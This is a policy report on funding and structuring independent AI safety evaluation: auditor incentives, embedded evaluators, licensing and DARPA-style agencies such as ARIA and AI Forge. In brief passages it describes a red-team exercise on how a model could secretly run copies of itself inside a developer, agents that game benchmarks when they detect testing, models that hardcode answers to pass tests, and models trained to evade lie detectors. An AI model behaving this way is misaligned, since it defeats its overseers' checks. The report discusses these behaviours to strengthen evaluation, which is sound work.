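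Random assignment is harder because it needs many auditors who can do the same job. Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and they specialise, so random assignment might send biologists to test a model's hacking skills. A funder could draw lots among the two or three teams qualified for each kind of test, but a developer could easily stay on good terms with all of them.

Back-checks look more promising. A second team would repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, which could deter soft tests. The firm in the earlier example has four customers, whose contracts are worth £6m in total over three years. If it faced a one in five chance of a back-check, and would lose all its business if caught going easy on a customer, the expected penalty would be £1.2m, well above the £450,000 it would save.

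That calculation assumes the back-check always exposes a soft test. If it exposes only one in three, the expected penalty falls to £400,000 and no longer deters the firm. AI tests might well have this problem. Competent technicians get similar readings from a factory chimney, but two honest teams can get very different results from the same model because one found a better way to prompt it. A back-check that finds a dangerous ability shows that the first team missed it, but not whether that team was lazy, unlucky or dishonest.

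The experiment also relied on a regulator that could order audits and close factories. Unless the law requires an audit, an AI developer can often refuse a test, choose which version of the model to provide, or end the arrangement. None of the three changes in Gujarat would help an evaluator without access to the model.

The effect may be smaller in AI evaluation. Gujarat's old system was so corrupt that it had plenty of room to improve, but nobody knows how often AI evaluators shade their results, because they have not faced the same kind of check. Their more likely fault is running a narrow test that leaves out the most worrying question, and comparing two sets of results would not reveal that.

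### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a new kind of access in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would let outside staff, called embedded evaluators, work within the company. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

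There is already a small precedent in the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. His task was to imagine being an evil version of Anthropic's model Claude and work out how it could run copies of itself within the company without getting caught. An evaluator who sends questions over the internet could not do this, because the answer depends on the company's own security and monitoring.

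An evaluator working inside the company can also check that the model being tested is the one customers will get. But an evaluator who works alongside the developers every day may start to see problems from their point of view, and may hope to work there later. American bank regulators face the same problem because they station examiners at the largest banks. US law bars a senior examiner from taking a job at the bank for a year after leaving the regulator. AI evaluators could accept a similar waiting period and move to a different company every year or so.

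It is unclear who will pay the embedded evaluators. If they come from METR, its current policy means its donors will pay. A commercial testing firm would probably bill the developer. It would then have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, and its staff would face the added pressure of working in the customer's office. The pledges would be much more convincing if the companies paid into a common pool and gave the evaluators fixed terms that a company could not cut short.

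### The case for company money

A funder that refused all help from companies would give up a lot, starting with large sums of money. One thousandth of Anthropic's operating expenses last year would be about $12m, more than the AI Safety Fund's original $10m target. Without company money, evaluators depend heavily on Coefficient Giving and a few other foundations, and an evaluator that can't risk annoying Coefficient is not fully independent either.

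The second is access and computing power. OpenAI argues that developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of compute, while outsiders are well placed to explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. This view benefits OpenAI because it implies that the most expensive safety research should stay in-house, but the point about access is correct.

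Companies also have knowledge that outside evaluators need. The engineers who trained a model know which safety measures they added late and which tests it nearly failed, and an evaluator who can question them will waste less time.

It also seems unfair to ask charities and taxpayers to pay for all the checking when developers create the risks and earn the profits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, covers its costs mainly through fees that those banks must pay even after a bad report.

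Company money is therefore least worrying when the company can't withhold it, can't choose who receives it, and isn't funding research that evaluates its own products. The Alignment Project mostly meets the last two conditions but not the first, because OpenAI gave £5.6m voluntarily and could give nothing next time.

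## How funded work reaches firms and markets

Research on testing AI systems does little for anyone's safety until a developer, an auditor or a customer uses it. Suppose the imaginary lie detector works. It could reach users by five routes:

- Patents: the university patents the method and licenses it to a firm, which can then keep rivals from using it for up to 20 years.
- Open-source tools: the team puts its code online, and any auditor can start using it that day without paying or asking.
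- New companies: the researchers found a firm, raise money from investors and sell lie-detection tests.
- Trained people: a doctoral student who built the detector joins a developer, and brings knowledge that no paper records, such as which versions failed.
- Standards: a standards body turns the method into an agreed procedure, so a hospital that buys a chatbot can demand the test in its contract without understanding how it works.

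A single project can use several of these routes, but they sometimes conflict. A patent helps a new company raise money, but it also makes a standards body reluctant to adopt the method unless the owner promises to license it on fair terms. Open code spreads quickly but may leave nobody with the income to maintain it. Funders have the least control over the people a project trains, and usually struggle to measure what those people contribute.

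### How licence terms choose the route

A permissive open-source licence, such as the MIT licence that the AI Security Institute chose for Inspect, lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. A company could build a lie detector released under such a licence into a paid product and keep its improvements secret. A "copyleft" licence would instead require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code on the same terms. Permissive terms therefore suit a funder that wants the widest possible use and doesn't mind who profits.

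ARIA's usual terms favour new companies. ARIA does not take ownership of the inventions it pays for (ARIA, 2024). A university must offer the inventor a licence before it approaches anyone else, and ARIA caps the share of equity or royalties that the university can take from a spinout. A smaller university stake leaves the founders with more of the company after later investment rounds. If a university takes 25% of a new company and investors then buy 20% of it in each of three rounds, the founders keep 38%, compared with 46% if the university takes 10%. ARIA's *Standard Grant Agreement* (2024) includes a schedule of royalty percentages, so applicants can see them before signing.

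Inventors who keep ownership of their work may do nothing with it, so ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call sets a deadline. Teams own the software they build, but if they have taken no steps to sell or deploy it within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code under an open or permissive licence. This is a good rule for security software, which protects nobody until it is used. It will be hard to enforce, though, because a team could run one small pilot and call it a step towards deployment. ARIA will also have to check on teams a year after their projects end, which means late 2028 for projects that finish in November 2027.

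The same call treats evidence differently from the product, requiring teams to publish every specification and proof so that outsiders can check what the software guarantees. A company could then sell a firewall with proven guarantees while its customers and competitors read the proof. In practice, though, nobody can fully check a proof about code they cannot see, so teams may have to reveal more of their product than the ownership clause suggests.

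Some evidence suggests that such terms change what researchers do with their results. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Sabrina Howell summarises a study she wrote with Tania Babina and others, which followed people employed on grants at 22 American universities. When researchers lost federal funding, their chance of founding a high-tech start-up fell by nearly half, their chance of being named on a patent doubled, and they published less. This is partly because private funders replaced some of the federal money. Federal awards typically leave the results to the researchers, while companies claim them by contract.

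If the same happens in AI safety, company funding could affect who benefits from the research as well as how honestly tests are done. A developer that pays for a detection method and owns the result can use it privately, so its rivals' customers get no protection from it.

### Four studies of what happens after an award

A good firm might have succeeded without its grant, so a study of the grant's effect needs a comparison group of equally promising firms that did not receive one.

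*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compares firms that won and lost grant competitions at the US energy department. The grants come from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, through which 11 federal agencies fund small firms. A winner received up to $150,000 to spend about nine months showing that an idea could work (Phase 1), and could then apply for up to $1m more (Phase 2). In each competition, officials ranked around ten applicants, and a separate office then decided how many to fund, usually one or two. Because the officials did not know the cutoff when they ranked the firms, a firm just above it should on average be about as good as one just below it. Economists call comparing the two a regression discontinuity design, and it comes close to a random experiment.

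*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) uses the same design to compare two kinds of competition at the US Air Force. The conventional competitions asked for specific products, such as a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018, the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need. Both kinds used the same process to select winners. The main comparison covers 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards.

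Both studies follow the firms that applied. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, instead looked for benefits to other firms. They traced NIH's medical research grants to the resulting papers, and those papers to the company patents that cited them. To separate the effect of money from the promise of a field, they used chance differences in how many applications near the funding line won grants. Suppose ten applications in one research area score close to the line, where about half should win. If seven win, the area gets two more grants than expected, for reasons that have little to do with its promise. They then checked whether areas that got extra grants in this way produced more company patents.

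The study of a programme-manager agency has a weaker design. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with more than 1,200 other young clean-energy firms, adjusting for age, technology, earlier patents and earlier investment. The comparison group included applicants that ARPA-E had encouraged to submit full proposals and then rejected.

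The patent and revenue figures for the energy grants in the table come from a later government report, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019). The venture capital figure comes from an early draft of the original paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014).

| Study | Funding model | Inventions | Business outcomes |
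|---|---|---|---|
| Howell, energy grants | Small first awards on set topics | Patents, weighted by citations, up about 250% | Chance of raising venture capital up from 10% to 19%; revenue up 15% |
| Howell and colleagues, Air Force | Open topics | Chance of a patent up 8.9 percentage points | Chance of venture capital up 12 points; chance of a later military contract up 11.4 points |
| Howell and colleagues, Air Force | Tightly specified topics | No positive effect | No positive effect, but a higher chance of winning more SBIR awards |
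| Azoulay and colleagues, NIH | Peer-reviewed grants | 2.7 more company patents for each extra $10m | Not measured directly |
| Goldstein and colleagues, ARPA-E | Programme-manager agency | About twice the patents of similar start-ups | No clear advantage over similar start-ups |

The rows can't be ranked against one another because they cover different fields and outcomes, and no study had both a panel and a programme manager assess the same applicants.

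### Small first awards

If a $150,000 award raises a firm's chance of getting venture capital by nine percentage points, the government has to make about 11 awards, at a cost of $1.7m, for one additional firm to get investment. A $1m Phase 2 award would have to raise the chance by 60 points to match that. In Howell's 2014 draft, the effect of Phase 2 on venture capital was either tiny or negative, although the estimates were imprecise. The 2019 report found that Phase 2 doubled citation-weighted patents but had no significant effect on jobs, pay or revenue. Even the patent result is probably too favourable, because too few firms applied for Phase 2 for the cutoff method to be usable, and the winners may have been better firms to begin with.

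NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* reports Howell's conclusion that more one-off grants to small, young firms may stimulate more innovation than fewer, larger grants that follow a firm through several stages. Young firms benefited more, and each earlier award a firm had won reduced the effect of another award on its patents by about 20%.

Second-stage money may still be useful in other settings. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and a disproportionate share of them had found venture capital. Phase 2's rules discouraged them by requiring firms to keep the same business strategy and stay no more than half owned by investors. The government was therefore choosing among firms that investors had often passed over. For safety research with no commercial customer, a second grant may be the only way to continue.

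Howell also investigated why the first award helps. It more likely helps by paying for a prototype than by acting as a government seal of approval for investors. Officials' rankings did not predict which firms would do well, so a sensible investor would learn very little from the award itself. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that makes machines to generate electricity from ocean waves, won a Phase 1 grant in May 2011 for engineering and tests. Six months later it raised $1.6m from investors, and its chief executive said the test results had helped.

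Santoleri et al. reached the same conclusion about a European grant scheme. Firms that received only its "quality stamp", without any money, did no better afterwards. A funder of AI evaluation start-ups should therefore not expect a badge for good proposals to replace a grant. A certificate for a finished product is different because it gives customers information that the firm's own tests can't.

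Studies differ on how far a funded firm's success benefits others. In a 2014 draft, Howell found that the first award had no effect on patent citations and took this as a sign that little knowledge spread to other firms. Cohen et al. (2026) are more optimistic, writing that the same department's grants can stimulate complementary innovation by other firms. The NIH study is better evidence because it measured benefits outside the funded laboratories. Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so a funder that counted only patents on its chosen disease would have missed them.

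That result supports open publication and some patience with researchers who stray from their original topic. It also suggests a way to judge AI safety funding, which is to trace who uses a paper or tool, including people in fields the funder had not thought of.

### Open calls and tight specifications

The Air Force results seriously weaken the case for having officials specify exactly what they want. The conventional awards had no measurable benefit even before the open competition existed, so losing their best applicants to it cannot alone explain the result. The conventional awards mainly helped firms win more awards of the same kind, an effect Howell and colleagues call "lock-in".

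Open calls worked partly by attracting different firms. Their applicants were younger than those to conventional calls, and more of them came from places like Silicon Valley. Anduril, a weapons start-up, won its first government contract through an open call in 2019 and had at least $756m in military contracts by the end of 2023. It already had venture investors, so it might have won government work without the open call. Attracting new firms does not explain the whole effect, because openness also helped firms that had previously applied to conventional calls, and conventional topics that left more room for firms' own ideas led to more patenting than narrow ones.

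Jason Rathje, a co-author of the study, worked for the Air Force, and the open programme was an Air Force reform. The study's design leaves limited room for bias, because applicants' ranks and later contracts are on record. A bigger limitation is that the open calls encouraged firms to adapt something they were already developing for private customers. This works well for drones or software, but it would work less well for a test of whether a model hides its abilities, if no private customer has asked for one.

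The results also aren't evidence against programme managers in general, because a good programme thesis specifies a capability and lets teams propose different ways to achieve it, whereas a conventional Air Force topic specifies the product. A manager who wants outsiders to test a secret AI model, for example, could set that goal and let teams propose special chips, cryptography or a locked room. She would still need tight specifications where one team's software has to run on another team's machine.

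The ARPA-E comparison is weaker evidence of causation. Goldstein and colleagues estimated that funded firms patented at 1.5 to 3.2 times the normal rate, but could not rule out that the agency picks firms that would have patented more anyway. Before the awards, 56% of the funded start-ups had raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected ones. The funded firms later did better in business than the rejected firms, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups. With only 25 firms, a real effect could have gone undetected. The data are compatible with ARPA-E firms raising from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much venture capital as similar firms.

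Goldstein and colleagues also found that start-ups with SBIR awards patented at about half the rate of other clean-energy firms. This is compatible with Howell's finding that the awards greatly increased patenting, because a grant can do a great deal for a firm that would otherwise have produced almost nothing and still leave it behind a rival that never needed help. A funder that wants its money to make a difference should therefore often choose the weaker firm, even though the rival would be a more impressive recipient.

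*ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*, in Physics Today, reports that researchers think inventions funded by ARPA-E need further government programmes and market incentives to reach the market. More research money can't fix a shortage of customers, which is also a problem for AI assurance.

### The market for AI assurance

DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance and added about £1bn a year to the economy. It thought the market could exceed £6.5bn by 2035, which would require growth of about 18% a year. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. The others included consultancies and technology companies that also do other work, so the £1bn estimate depends heavily on how much of their business is counted as assurance. The forecast also comes from the department that promotes the industry, so it is better read as an ambition.

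Much of the AI assurance sold to companies has little to do with the dangers that safety researchers study. For example, a consultant might check a bank's lending software for racial bias or help a retailer write an AI policy. These services are useful, but growth in them would not show that anyone was getting better at detecting a deceptive model.

In September 2025, DSIT announced an £11m AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of testing and checking AI systems, equal to about 1% of the AI assurance sector's estimated annual value. The fund would pay for 100 small projects if it were divided into first awards of £110,000. If each award had the same effect as an American energy grant, nine more firms would attract venture capital.

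The real number would probably be lower, because the effects Howell found were strongest where firms struggled most to raise money, and investors have been much keener on AI than they were on wave power. Venture capital is also a doubtful goal for evaluators because it creates a conflict of interest. For a non-profit evaluator, a better measure of success would be whether independent auditors still use its method two years later.

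Grants can pay for developing an audit method, but someone then has to pay for the audits. The Air Force study helps explain why having a likely buyer matters even at the research stage. A small award from the military carries an implied promise of larger contracts if the product works, and firms could show investors that a big customer was interested. A start-up that builds tests for AI models can show investors the same only if it can say who will buy the tests.

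### How law creates buyers

A law can create customers for auditing firms by making audits compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028. The delay gives new auditing firms time to raise money and hire staff before developers have to buy audits.

As a hypothetical example, if a law required each of ten developers to buy a £1m audit every year, the market would be worth £10m a year, nearly as much as the whole Innovation Fund. A start-up that expected to win a fifth of that market could show investors a forecast of £6m in revenue over three years. If the audits were voluntary and each customer had a 30% chance of dropping out each year after the first, the expected revenue would fall to about £4.4m, and investors might well doubt even that figure.

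The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Six technology companies signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It may still bring auditors some early business, because a company that has publicly promised an audit will find it embarrassing to cancel, but this gives lenders little assurance that an auditor could repay a loan.

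Compulsory buyers may not want the product, which is a serious problem. A bank worried about a chatbot will look for a thorough auditor, but a developer that needs an audit only to comply with the law has reason to look for a cheap auditor that will pass it. The factories in Gujarat had the same incentive.

California's AB 1405 uses a public registry to address the supply of auditors. A registry helps buyers find auditors and lets the state record complaints. It is much less useful as evidence of skill, because a firm can register correctly and still be bad at testing models. To remove firms for poor work, the state would have to identify that work, and back-checks like Gujarat's are probably the only reliable way to do so.

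Laws that require audits also give funders a reason to pay for a shared auditing method. If audits begin without one, each auditor will use its own method and buyers will be unable to compare the results. Developing and agreeing a shared method can easily take several years, so a funder that wants one ready by 2028 has little time left. An open-source method makes particular sense because every auditor needs the same basic tools, and once audits are compulsory, auditing firms will have a steady income from which to maintain them.

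### When safety tools speed up capabilities

An old objection to safety research is that some of it makes AI more capable. A tool for checking a model's work may also help a developer train a stronger model, and that model may be dangerous before protections are ready. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is a good test of this objection because it plans to give its toolkit to AI companies.

David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in the interview about its change of course that these companies are eager for hard new tasks to train their models on. ARIA will release the toolkit as open source so that they can use it to improve their models' formal reasoning, which a machine can check. A small piece of trusted software, called a kernel, would check each proof a model wrote, and the model would get a reward only for valid proofs.

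Developers often train models to write code by running the code against a set of tests. A model can learn to pass those tests without solving the problem, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code. This doesn't work when the model must prove that its code meets a specification, because the proof has to cover every possible input. Training on proofs could therefore make this kind of cheating less common, at least when the specification describes what people want.

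It could also produce models that are better at mathematics and programming in general, skills a model would need to do AI research. On this view, British taxpayers would be paying for part of the companies' model training. The companies could also afford to build the tools themselves.

Dalrymple replies that the arrangement is a "win-win", because models that are better at proving things make the toolkit more valuable. He is right that better models help. According to ARIA, one famous project took about 27 person-years to verify 9,300 lines of code, so the toolkit will have little effect on security unless AI does most of the work. But his argument shows only that the benefits grow with the models' capabilities, not that they grow faster than the risks.

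A better reply is that companies are already moving in this direction. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a test in which publicly available models, without ARIA's toolkit, wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. If companies would soon develop the same skills anyway, releasing the toolkit speeds them up very little and gives defenders free tools.

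But ARIA can't rely too heavily on this reply, because Dalrymple also said the toolkit and its examples could be "invaluable" to the companies. If they are, the release will speed up capabilities, but if the companies would manage almost as well without them, it will do little for AI training. The two claims are consistent only if the toolkit mainly changes what companies train their models to do, by making proofs a more attractive target than tests. That is plausible and would be beneficial, but nobody has yet shown it.

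ARIA took the objection more seriously in the part of the programme it cancelled, an £18m machine-learning organisation. The organisation would have had to stop its model weights and important algorithms from leaking. ARIA set no fixed rule on the organisation's intellectual property, but asked applicants to explain when they would publish an invention and when they would keep it secret.

It is reasonable to treat a kernel differently from a model trained to find proofs, because a kernel can only check proofs and so would help an attacker much less. The example problems are a harder case because companies would train models on them. ARIA could release the checking software and most of the examples, but keep some back to test whether the companies' models had really improved. Withholding those examples would slow the companies only slightly.

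ARIA could do little through licence terms to keep the toolkit away from AI companies. An open-source licence, under the usual definition, cannot exclude a type of user or purpose. A special licence that banned AI training would also put off ordinary software firms, the users ARIA most needs, because their lawyers would have to work out whether it applied to them.

The benefit is potentially large but very uncertain. ARIA suggests that a robust defence against purely technical cyberattacks would be worth at least £1 trillion a year worldwide. It bases this on a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020, and on estimates that 30–40% of the cost comes from attacks on software itself rather than from tricks such as phishing. A £20m call that produces a few well-protected components could deliver only a tiny part of the value of solving the whole problem, and only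 if people install them.

The objection to publishing is stronger for some safety tools than for a proof checker. If ARIA publishes a proof checker, a model trained against it learns to write correct proofs, but a developer that trains a model against a published lie detector may teach it to lie in ways the detector misses. The detector's builders would do better to give it to auditors under a restricted licence, even though fewer people will use it.

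## Which features have worked when copied to other fields

Most of the evidence on DARPA's methods comes from weapons, chips and clean energy, so anyone who wants to use those methods for AI evaluation needs to know which ones still work in a new field. Since 2002, governments have copied the agency for homeland security, intelligence, energy, health and general research, with mixed results.

### What a copy has to contain

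*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) identifies two main elements of the "ARPA model". One is administrative flexibility, such as the freedom to hire experts from outside the civil service. The other is the authority of programme staff to design programmes, select projects and manage them actively.

Expert programme managers and flexible contracts depend on each other. A manager with authority to move money can do little with that authority if she has to wait six months for another department's lawyers. An agency that has flexible contracts but lacks expert managers will sign agreements faster but choose them badly.

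Azoulay and colleagues expect the model to suit research that has a practical aim, concerns early-stage technologies, and takes place where the existing innovation system works badly. Early-stage technologies are those near the start of the S-curve, a common picture of technical progress in which performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Public money makes the most difference near the start because companies will usually pay for the period of rapid improvement themselves.

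AI evaluation fits this description well because it has a practical aim, its methods are immature, and developers buy too little of it. But the description leaves out who will use the results and who can interfere with the agency, and the copies have differed most on these two points.

### Six copies of DARPA

| Agency | Budget | Freedoms | Intended users | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSARPA (US homeland security, 2002) | $500m authorised for its first year, but it never controlled a fund of that size | Flexible hiring and other transactions, but no independence from its parent directorate | Border, airport and coastguard agencies | Lost most of its projects in a 2006 reorganisation |
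| IARPA (US intelligence, 2006) | Secret | Fixed-term managers with wide discretion; other agencies handle many of its contracts | Intelligence agencies | Strong research results, patchy use |
| ARPA-E (US energy, 2007) | $400m to start in 2009; about $460m in fiscal 2024 | Flexible hiring and contracts; its director reports to the energy secretary | Energy companies, with no guaranteed buyer | Patents and follow-on investment, but no transformation of energy |
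| SPRIND (Germany, 2019) | About €1bn planned over ten years | Few until a law of 2023 | Customers of the companies it backs | No large breakthrough yet |
| ARPA-H (US health, 2022) | $1.5bn in fiscal 2024 | Flexible hiring and contracts; its director reports to the health secretary | Patients, hospitals and insurers | Too early to judge |
| ARIA (UK, 2023) | £220m planned for 2026/27 | Its own Act of Parliament and a single business case | No fixed user | Too early to judge |

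HSARPA is the most instructive case because it had most of DARPA's legal powers and still failed. Congress let it hire flexibly and use other transactions, and some of its first staff came from DARPA. But its director reported to the head of the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate, who controlled the money. Soon after the attacks of September 2001, the department's operational agencies wanted equipment they could install in airports and border posts straight away, and most of the money went to these short-term needs. In 2006 a new head of the directorate reorganised it into six subject divisions, which took over most of HSARPA's projects.

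A committed user can damage an agency that has no protected budget. A fund for evaluation research would face the same risk inside a government institute that tests AI models. When a developer offers the institute two weeks with an important new model, its managers will be tempted to borrow researchers working on next year's methods to test it. But we can't tell from HSARPA which weakness mattered most, because it lacked independence, stable leadership and its own money all at once.

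IARPA had a similar kind of user but kept its research separate. Between 2011 and 2015 it ran a forecasting tournament in which university teams estimated the chances of world events, such as a change of government. IARPA scored every forecast against what happened. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did so much better than its competitors that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. The ARPA model worked as intended here, with a clear metric, rival approaches and a manager willing to stop funding the weaker teams.

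But American intelligence agencies made little use of the result. Their internal prediction market closed in 2020 after about ten years, having never become a regular part of analysts' work. Analysts already had an established way of writing reports, and nobody required them to add a probability from a crowd. An agency that funds research for its own use may still not change how it works, so an evaluation programme should find out early who will act on a bad score.

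ARPA-E has copied DARPA's internal methods most fully, including the discretion to overrule reviewers and stop projects. The National Academies' 2017 assessment found no sign that it was failing or needed reform. About a quarter of the teams it supported had raised follow-on funding, roughly half had published in peer-reviewed journals, and 13% had obtained patents. These figures show an active research programme, but not what the same teams would have done under ordinary grants. The better-controlled study of its start-ups found more patents but no clear business advantage.

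The energy department does not buy power stations the way the Pentagon buys aircraft. An ARPA-E team that builds a better battery still has to compete with factories that have spent decades lowering their costs. ARPA-E employs specialists to help teams find customers, but they can't create demand. The agency has also depended on supporters in Congress. The first Trump administration proposed closing it in every budget from fiscal 2018 to 2021, but Congress increased its funding.

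ARPA-H was meant to work much like DARPA from the start. Eric Lander, then President Biden's science adviser, described a plan with limited terms and the flexibility to start and stop projects at a moment's notice, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*. Critics worried mainly about whether it should be part of NIH. Somani et al. report concerns that it would struggle to specialise in high-risk work there and would take money from the rest of NIH.

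Congress placed ARPA-H within NIH but had its director report to the health secretary, and barred it from NIH's campuses. These rules protected it from NIH but not from politicians, and in February 2025 the new presidential administration dismissed its first director, Renee Wegrzyn. Programme managers may reasonably wonder whether their own programmes will last. None of ARPA-H's programmes has run long enough to show whether its treatments work, and any treatment that does will still need approval from regulators and payment from insurers.

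SPRIND started with the name and mission of a breakthrough agency but few of the freedoms. German ministries had to approve many of its larger decisions, and public-sector pay rules made it hard to recruit people from industry. A law that took effect at the end of 2023 relaxed these limits. Germany could have learned from the American copies of DARPA that the limits would cause problems, but it took about four years to relax them. Any comparison of SPRIND's results with DARPA's has to allow for that delay.

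SPRIND is also only a partial copy. It accepts ideas from anyone and sets up companies to develop some of them, so it works partly like an investor. In its "challenges", it pays several teams in stages to pursue the same goal and drops the weaker ones. It has used this format to develop tools that detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound). Staged competitions are probably the easiest part of the model to copy, because they need a clear goal and a judge but not a manager who spends four years on one problem.

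ARIA has the strongest legal protection of the six. Ministers cannot dissolve it before 2032, although they could still cut its budget. Its change of course in *Safeguarded AI* shows that it can redirect a programme in practice. But it has no built-in customer like the Pentagon, so its directors have to find users for each programme.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is the most direct attempt so far to apply DARPA's methods to AI safety. Unlike most DARPA programmes, it began as a White House proposal. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead the programme in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body.

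In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The resulting report, DARPA's *AI Forge*, lists 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control and resistance to attack. NSF says the organisers will revisit the challenges every six months.

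The updates are a sensible response to the fast progress that overtook the original plans for TrojAI and *Safeguarded AI*. But unsuccessful teams can revise and resubmit their ideas only if the ideas still match the published challenges, so under a six-month cycle a researcher may spend months on a problem that is then removed from the list.

One challenge concerns tests that predict how an AI agent will behave in real use. DARPA says today's fixed benchmarks predict this badly, and that agents can game them once they learn they are being tested. DARPA wants evaluators to change the agent's surroundings during the test and to estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance. These aims are close to what AI safety researchers most want from evaluation.

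But the challenges are questions without targets. The prediction challenge does not specify how accurate a forecast has to be, over what period or for which kind of agent. A DARPA programme manager would normally have to settle these points to answer the Heilmeier question about exams. AI Forge leaves them to the applicants, as a grant programme would, so the teams' results will be hard to compare.

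Involving the users also affected which questions were studied. Another challenge concerns models that keep learning after release, which attackers could corrupt through the data. The report "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and the challenge is to make such models secure. It doesn't cover whether the armed forces should use them at all, which a safety researcher might ask first. Although a committed user makes it more likely that someone will adopt the results, it also reduces the chance that anyone will fund a study concluding that the product is a bad idea.

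#### How AI Forge chooses projects

*About AI Forge*, from GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes the selection process. Riverside Research, a non-profit that works mainly on defence, sends the call to member universities and collects a five-page abstract from each interested team. A governing council picks some teams for a pitch day and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. After 12 months, the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

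A university may submit only one abstract per cycle, addressing one challenge. If it submits more, the council considers only the first that meets the rules. This limits the council's reading to about 130 short documents and gives small universities the same number of entries as Carnegie Mellon or Berkeley. But a university with six good groups can put only one forward. The other five can still join other universities' bids as partners, which the rules allow without limit.

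The rule also adds a round of selection inside each university, where administrators have to sign a letter of endorsement. Suppose a conventional proposal has an 80% chance of passing each of three rounds (the university, the abstract review and the pitch), and a divisive proposal has a 50% chance. If the judgements are independent, the conventional proposal has a 51% chance of winning and the divisive one has 12.5%. This makes the conventional proposal about four times as likely to win, compared with 1.6 times if there were only one round. The procedure therefore seems likely to filter out many of the riskiest ideas, even though AI Forge calls its projects high-risk.

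AI Forge takes its short timetable, military users and final demonstration from DARPA, and its reliance on university researchers who propose their own projects from NSF. CAISI connects the programme to the government's testing of advanced models. AI Forge has a DARPA programme manager, Matthew Marge, but a governing council makes the final selection, and that council comes from neither DARPA nor NSF. GovSignals names 13 government sponsors but not the council's members, so outsiders cannot tell how much expertise in AI safety the council has.

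This matters because the ARPA model centres on giving expert managers discretion. A council drawn from many agencies can make sure the portfolio includes something each agency cares about, but will find it harder to back a project that only one member believes in. It may also find it harder to combine two teams' work halfway through the year, since no council member manages the teams full time.

#### Money, access and openness

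The first cycle capped each project at $1.5m, including university overheads but not cloud computing. In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA had suggested a wider range of $750,000 to $3m or more. A US Department of War (formerly Department of Defense) announcement, reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, lists $40m beside the programme's name without giving a period. That would pay for 26 projects at the $1.5m cap.

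A twelve-month project is long enough to build and test a tool, but too short to fund a doctorate or recruit a new team. At the recent rate of progress, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow about eightfold in that time. Short projects with a new call for proposals every six months suit that pace, provided that good teams can win further funding without a gap.

The non-profit administrator may save time, because the government can make one agreement with Riverside, which then deals with the universities. DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed such a subcontract within 30 days of selection, and what usually delayed them. Asking this before a programme begins is useful because a three-month legal negotiation would seriously delay a one-year project.

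The rules on staff may cause more difficulty, because many of the doctoral students and postdocs in American AI laboratories come from abroad. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage. Independent evaluators such as METR cannot apply on their own, but they could partner with a university.

AI Forge encourages teams to release their work under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and DARPA told universities unwilling to share their inventions not to respond to its request. This openness should help the results spread, but tools such as lie detectors are safer under a restricted licence.

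The programme promises researchers access to frontier models, which it will provide through the cloud in the first cycle. This is enough for many evaluations, but interpretability researchers usually need a model's internal activations, which companies do not normally expose to cloud customers. They may have to work on models with public weights and hope that their methods also work on frontier models.

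Companies will also have some influence over the tests. They helped choose the challenges, and DARPA said company representatives who join the forum could read the universities' June submissions. On its programme page, DARPA invites the companies to "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". A developer's engineers know where current tests fail, so their advice is valuable, but a company that helps design the test for its own product has an interest in what the test leaves out.

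In late August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. No first award seems to have been announced since then, so the programme has no results to judge.

### NSF's X-Labs

NSF's X-Labs programme copies DARPA's use of legal agreements called other transactions, but not its use of programme managers. X-Labs supports independent research organisations, whereas most NSF money goes to universities. NSF and the Department of War list both X-Labs and AI Forge as areas for cooperation.

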